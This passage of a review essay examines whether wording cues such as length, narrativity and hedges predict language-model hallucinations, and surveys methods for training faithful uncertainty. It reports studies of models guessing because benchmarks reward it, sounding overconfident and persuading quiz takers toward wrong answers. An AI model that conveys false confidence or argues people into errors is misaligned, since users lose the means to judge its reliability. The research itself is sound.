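Zhao and colleagues instead conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. They compared 400 words on one topic, such as a person's career, with 400 words divided between two topics. Across the same topics, the divided version was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. This fits their explanation, but the checking system may contribute to the result. It counts a claim as an error if it finds no support for it, and longer accounts of one topic probably include more facts that are true but hard to find online.

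Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found a similar pattern in image descriptions by three older vision-language models. Invented objects tended to appear late in the description, but they appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, or described part of it in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes leave the model with fewer real objects to mention, so it may run out of them sooner.

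A claim's position may therefore help a reader a little in finding errors. In GPT-4o's biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence were supported, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. Most of the drop comes right after the first sentence, so the closing lines of a long biography deserve only slightly more suspicion than the early ones.

### Difficulty, datasets and prompts

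Hard questions can also produce both longer answers and more errors, as the diagnosis requests in *HalluCXR* did. Comparing answers to the same question rules out this explanation. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question and drawing on the same source text. Hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. However, the shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while some faithful answers had only one, which suggests that many faithful answers are phrases copied from the filing. The gap in length may therefore come from how the dataset was built, as with HaluEval.

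The same data can test the advice to distrust specific detail. Numbers appeared in 71.1% of hallucinated answers and 66.9% of faithful ones. With so many answers, chance can't explain the gap, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the presence of a number barely changes the odds that an answer is hallucinated.

Prompts can also change the relationship between length and error. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that requested a particular length and structure cut the hallucination rate of one instruction-tuned model from 83.6% to 12.3% and of another from 72.8% to 14.8%. The prompt may have changed which claims the models made, so length may not be the cause. Either way, a length cut-off chosen under one prompt could give very misleading results under another.

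### Hallucinations that read like stories

In 2024, researchers reported that hallucinated text is also more like a story. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or not. A text's *narrativity* is the probability the classifier gives to its being a story. They applied it to three sets of dialogue replies. The published averages and standard deviations give these effect sizes, leaving out replies that were only partly hallucinated:

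| Dataset | Narrativity, hallucinated | Narrativity, not hallucinated | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The AUROCs are calculated on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Narrativity predicts errors on FaithDial and BEGIN nearly as well as length predicts them on trivia questions. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT was instructed to write the false replies, the difference in narrativity is statistically significant but almost useless for predicting errors.

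The two larger effects, in FaithDial and BEGIN, may come from the labels. In both datasets, a hallucination is a reply that goes beyond a supplied text. A remark such as "My grandmother used to grow these" is story-like, and an encyclopedia article can't support it even if it is true. Sui and colleagues also counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including those labeled "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply like "That's interesting" makes no claim and tells no story, so counting it as truthful widens the gap for reasons unrelated to factual errors. In addition, people wrote the original FaithDial replies, so that result isn't about language models, and BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of GPT-2 and other early models.

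In the paper's regression, a rise of 0.1 in narrativity was associated with about 7% higher odds of hallucination. Length is another possible explanation for this link, because a longer reply has more room for a story and the regression does not adjust for length.

The agreement between FaithDial and BEGIN is only weak confirmation, since BEGIN started as a preliminary study for FaithDial and uses similar labels. A proper retest would use errors that current chatbots make unprompted, compare true and false answers of the same length to the same question, and leave out replies that make no factual claim.

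## Why wording and truth come apart

None of the surface features examined so far can show that an answer is correct, and most are weak even at ranking answers by reliability. The general argument is that an answer's truth depends on the world while its wording depends on the writer, that training shapes a model's tone and accuracy by different means, and that an instruction can change the tone without giving the model new knowledge. Each premise is true, but none shows that wording carries no information.

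### One changed date

"Ada Lovelace was born in London on 10 December 1815" is true. Changing "10" to "11" makes the sentence false and leaves its length, hedges, numbers and place names as they were. Any suspicion score S built from such counts gives both versions the same value:

S(true sentence) = S(false sentence)

A correct and an incorrect answer can have identical wording features if they differ only in the date they give for Ada Lovelace's birthday. In a set of such pairs, a score based on those features ties on every pair, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 however many features it combines. A reader who knows Lovelace's birthday can still spot the mistake, but not from the style.

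In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A sentence stating someone's birthday can be worded the same way with the right date or any of the 364 wrong ones.

This rules out a perfect cue but not a useful one, because a model's errors cluster on certain facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has had only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Most of those birthdays will belong to obscure people. If the model also writes about obscure people in a different style, style will predict errors, although a reader can often tell from the question that the person is obscure.

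Real wrong answers can also differ from right ones by much more than a date. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually contains different steps. The text-only program described in *Pinocchio* had an AUROC of 0.726 among responses to the same question. Researchers therefore can't infer from the one-word edit how much a cue reveals in practice and have to measure it.

### What training rewards

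A model learns style and facts from the same texts, but it sees far more examples of style. Millions of sentences show how to write a birth date, but perhaps only one contains the date a user wants, so the model's wording can be flawless even when the date is a guess. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar contrast between such facts and spelling, which follows patterns and which models rarely get wrong.

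Scoring also encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" even when p is 1%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

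Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model would answer instead of abstaining, but it explains less about hedges. A grader that looks only for the right name gives "I think it was Woody Allen" the same marks as "It was Woody Allen", so human preferences can determine the tone. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident,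 fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this bias. These arguments identify incentives but don't measure how much those incentives contribute to a model's confident tone.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that Tülu 3 was often more reluctant to express uncertainty than the instruction-trained Llama 3.1, even when the prompt asked for it. The two model families share the same base models, so the difference must come from later training.

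Tone and accuracy are sometimes related, however. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, review an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', although their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Someone who could compare the two versions might reasonably treat warmth as a warning, but someone who sees only the warm version could do so only if its wrong answers were warmer than its right ones, which the experiment does not establish.

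### Changing the tone on request

An instruction about a model's tone can also change the content of its answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B the same questions under two prompts, an ordinary one and one that also asked it to express uncertainty. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, the model named Woody Allen both times, but under the second prompt it added that it was unsure whether he was the sole director. For *Two of Us*, the second prompt changed both the tone and the director named, from Bruce Beresford to John Henderson. Across three sets of questions, asking for uncertainty raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

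Researchers can edit finished answers to change the wording while keeping the content fixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a model a finished answer and a list of hedges and tells it to adjust the tone while preserving the meaning. A simpler method, which Eikema and colleagues also use, is to add a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. An operator who added that sentence to every answer would make it useless as a sign of error without changing the model's knowledge.

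Stated confidence is just as easy to change. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked small models how likely they were to solve a problem, without having them solve it. They then *steered* the models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their activations. On mathematics problems, steering moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to as low as 23% and as high as 99%. When a model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in one response, stronger steering also reduced its accuracy.

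The subject of a forecast can affect a model's choice of words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues presented the same probabilities as forecasts about subjects such as cancer, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights. The subject alone affected how well the models' words matched the numbers.

A company can avoid much of this problem by measuring a cue with a fixed model, system prompt and type of question. The measurement is valid only under those conditions, and the company may not notice when they change. For example, Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with a version meant to repeat itself less, and kept the same name.

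### The case for hedges that report doubt

Models often have internal signs of doubt that don't appear in their text, which is the best reason to expect wording to become a better guide to reliability. Miao and Ungar trained a probe to predict, before the model began its answer, how often it would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores for right and wrong answers differed by 1.88 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed.

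The direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence. If they are right, training only has to connect the model's stated confidence to a signal that already exists.

They tested this by using the probe to set a target confidence for each question and steering the model's stated confidence towards it. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. However, an operator who already has the probe could show users its estimate instead of steering the model.

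The probe also makes its prediction before the model answers, so it mainly identifies questions the model tends to get wrong. Bulut's mathematics experiment showed that such a probe can be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. A hedge based on the probe's prediction would still help a reader who needs to know that a question is too hard for the model.

### Prompting or training a model to hedge faithfully

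Two methods from 2025 try to make hedges match a model's confidence. Both use a score from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). For an answer with N claims,

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain a claim sounds, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. Confidence again means agreement among repeated answers. Researchers average the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then across the bands. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

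Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. When the prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple prompt for each dataset, they still ranged only from 0.50 to 0.62.

MetaFaith, the method Liu and colleagues propose, changes only the system prompt. A strong language model writes a prompt that describes an assistant with a keen sense of its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. On the difficult factual questions in PopQA, this raised faithfulness from 0.60 to about 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Prompts with the hedging advice but no description of self-awareness reached about 0.67 and 0.69, so the advice accounted for at least half of the gain. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy was largely unchanged.

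Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method of Eikema and colleagues, changes the model itself:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. For each answer, a program calculates the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. A fixed scale turns that share into a phrase, such as "certain" above 0.9, "likely" between 0.55 and 0.70, or "impossible" at 0.1 and below.
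4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The researchers train the original model on the hedged answers.

The method does not require knowing which answers are correct. Faithfulness on PopQA rose in three models, from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, scored almost as well on two other question sets, but its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

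In about 54% of this model's PopQA answers, the resulting hedge was "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Read literally, that sentence denies the answer instead of hedging it, so "I don't know" would be clearer. The accuracy measure checks only whether the correct name appears, so a sentence that denies the correct answer still counts as correct.

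### The 2026 successor

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods and introduced a third, RLMF. The model attaches a numerical confidence to each sentence and is rewarded for correctness and for faithfulness, meaning how well the numbers match the agreement among its repeated answers. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, RLMF gives more weight to those where the model accurately predicted how faithful its numbers were. A separate language model then turns the numbers into hedges.

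The table shows averages over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a revised version, so its values aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| **MetaFaith** | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| **FUT** | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
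| **Training without the self-prediction weighting** | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| **RLMF, numbers** | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| **RLMF, hedges** | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

FUT lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 percentage points, a much larger drop than Eikema and colleagues had found with other models. The retest used only PopQA for FUT training but tested on mathematics and other very different tasks, which may explain part of the loss. RLMF raised Llama's accuracy by ten points, so it changed the answers as well as their tone. RLMF's faithfulness scores were also higher than those of GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), two much larger models given MetaFaith prompts.

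Other work also suggests that better statements of confidence don't have to reduce accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training Llama-3-8B to state its confidence raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) train only the expression of uncertainty, not the whole response, and report less overconfidence on factual, mathematical and multiple-choice questions. However, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, an overview from November 2026, still describes models' statements of uncertainty as often overconfident.

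### A designed signal needs its own test

This kind of training teaches the model to hedge as a way of reporting its confidence, rather than as an incidental feature of style. In the earlier invented example, the model's confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75, but its hedges reached only about 0.58. If the model hedged exactly when its confidence was low, its hedges would also reach 0.75. They couldn't do better than that without additional information.

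A high faithfulness score doesn't show that hedges identify errors. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and each answer agrees with 95% of the answers the model gives when asked the same question again. If it calls every answer "certain", its faithfulness is 0.95, but its wording distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with FUT can still be confidently wrong.

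The likelihood ratio of 2.2 for ordinary hedges therefore doesn't apply to a model with this training, whose hedges may be much better or worse signs of a wrong answer. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to count how often they appear in right and wrong answers to the relevant kind of question, and count again when the model or prompt changes. Readers also need to know how the company trained the model, as they do with admissions that an image is missing.

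### How readers and automated judges respond to tone

Tone may influence people even when it is a poor guide to truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

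| Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuader argued for the right answer** | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| **Persuader argued for the wrong answer** | 45.7% | 35.4% |

An analysis of the messages suggested that Claude succeeded partly because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders. The experiment didn't vary conviction while holding the arguments fixed, so this explanation is uncertain. The quiz takers still followed bad advice much less often than good advice, and Claude's advantage faded over repeated questions.

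Automated judges also respond to hedges. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote confident and hedged versions of answers to 100 job-interview questions, intending the content to be the same. Seven language models graded them on a five-point scale. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, which is about 20% lower. (The study's headline figure of 25.6% is close to what the same gap gives as a share of the lower score.)

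Some of the penalty might be deserved, because a hedge can slightly weaken a claim, but the researchers chose hedges that weren't meant to suggest a lack of knowledge. If judges like these also grade answers during training, they could teach a model to drop honest hedges. The study didn't test this, since it covered hiring and not the grading of factual answers.

People don't always prefer a confident tone. Human raters chose MetaFaith's answers 83% of the time over answers from a prompt that simply asked for uncertainty. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analyzed, users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both checking and challenging, and slightly more with checking. Prompting readers to check is one of the most useful effects a hedge could have, but these data can't show that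 the hedges caused the checking.

### When a weak cue is worth using

A weak cue is worth using when people can check only some of the answers, the cue takes almost no effort to use, and nobody assumes the other answers are correct. In the earlier case of 1,000 answers with a 10% error rate, about 25 of the 125 hedged answers were wrong. An editor who checked only the hedged answers would find about twice as many errors as by checking 125 at random, but would still miss about 75.

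The editor could also set aside 25 of each week's checks for randomly chosen answers without a hedge. The editor would find about three fewer errors a week, but after a year would have 1,300 such checks, enough to estimate how often unhedged answers are wrong and to notice if hedging stops predicting errors.

The editor should also consider how much harm a mistake could do when deciding which answers to check first. An unhedged answer about a drug dose may need checking before a hedged answer about a film director. If answer length or the type of question predicts errors better than hedges do, the editor should sort by that instead.

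### Comparing answers and checking sources

Conflicting answers to the same question can reveal an error even to a reader who doesn't know the correct answer. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, at least two had to be wrong.

A model can give similar answers every time and still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct number is 1. Comparing answers also costs money. Eikema and colleagues spent about $25 on GPT-5 to rate the tone of about 1,000 answers and compare each with 20 others, or roughly 2.5 cents per answer.

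Checking a source tests the claim itself. A reliable record of Lovelace's birth shows whether she was born on 10 or 11 December, which counting the words in an answer can't do. The reader has to find the relevant passage in the source, since a real citation may not support the claim. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't replace this check, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim.
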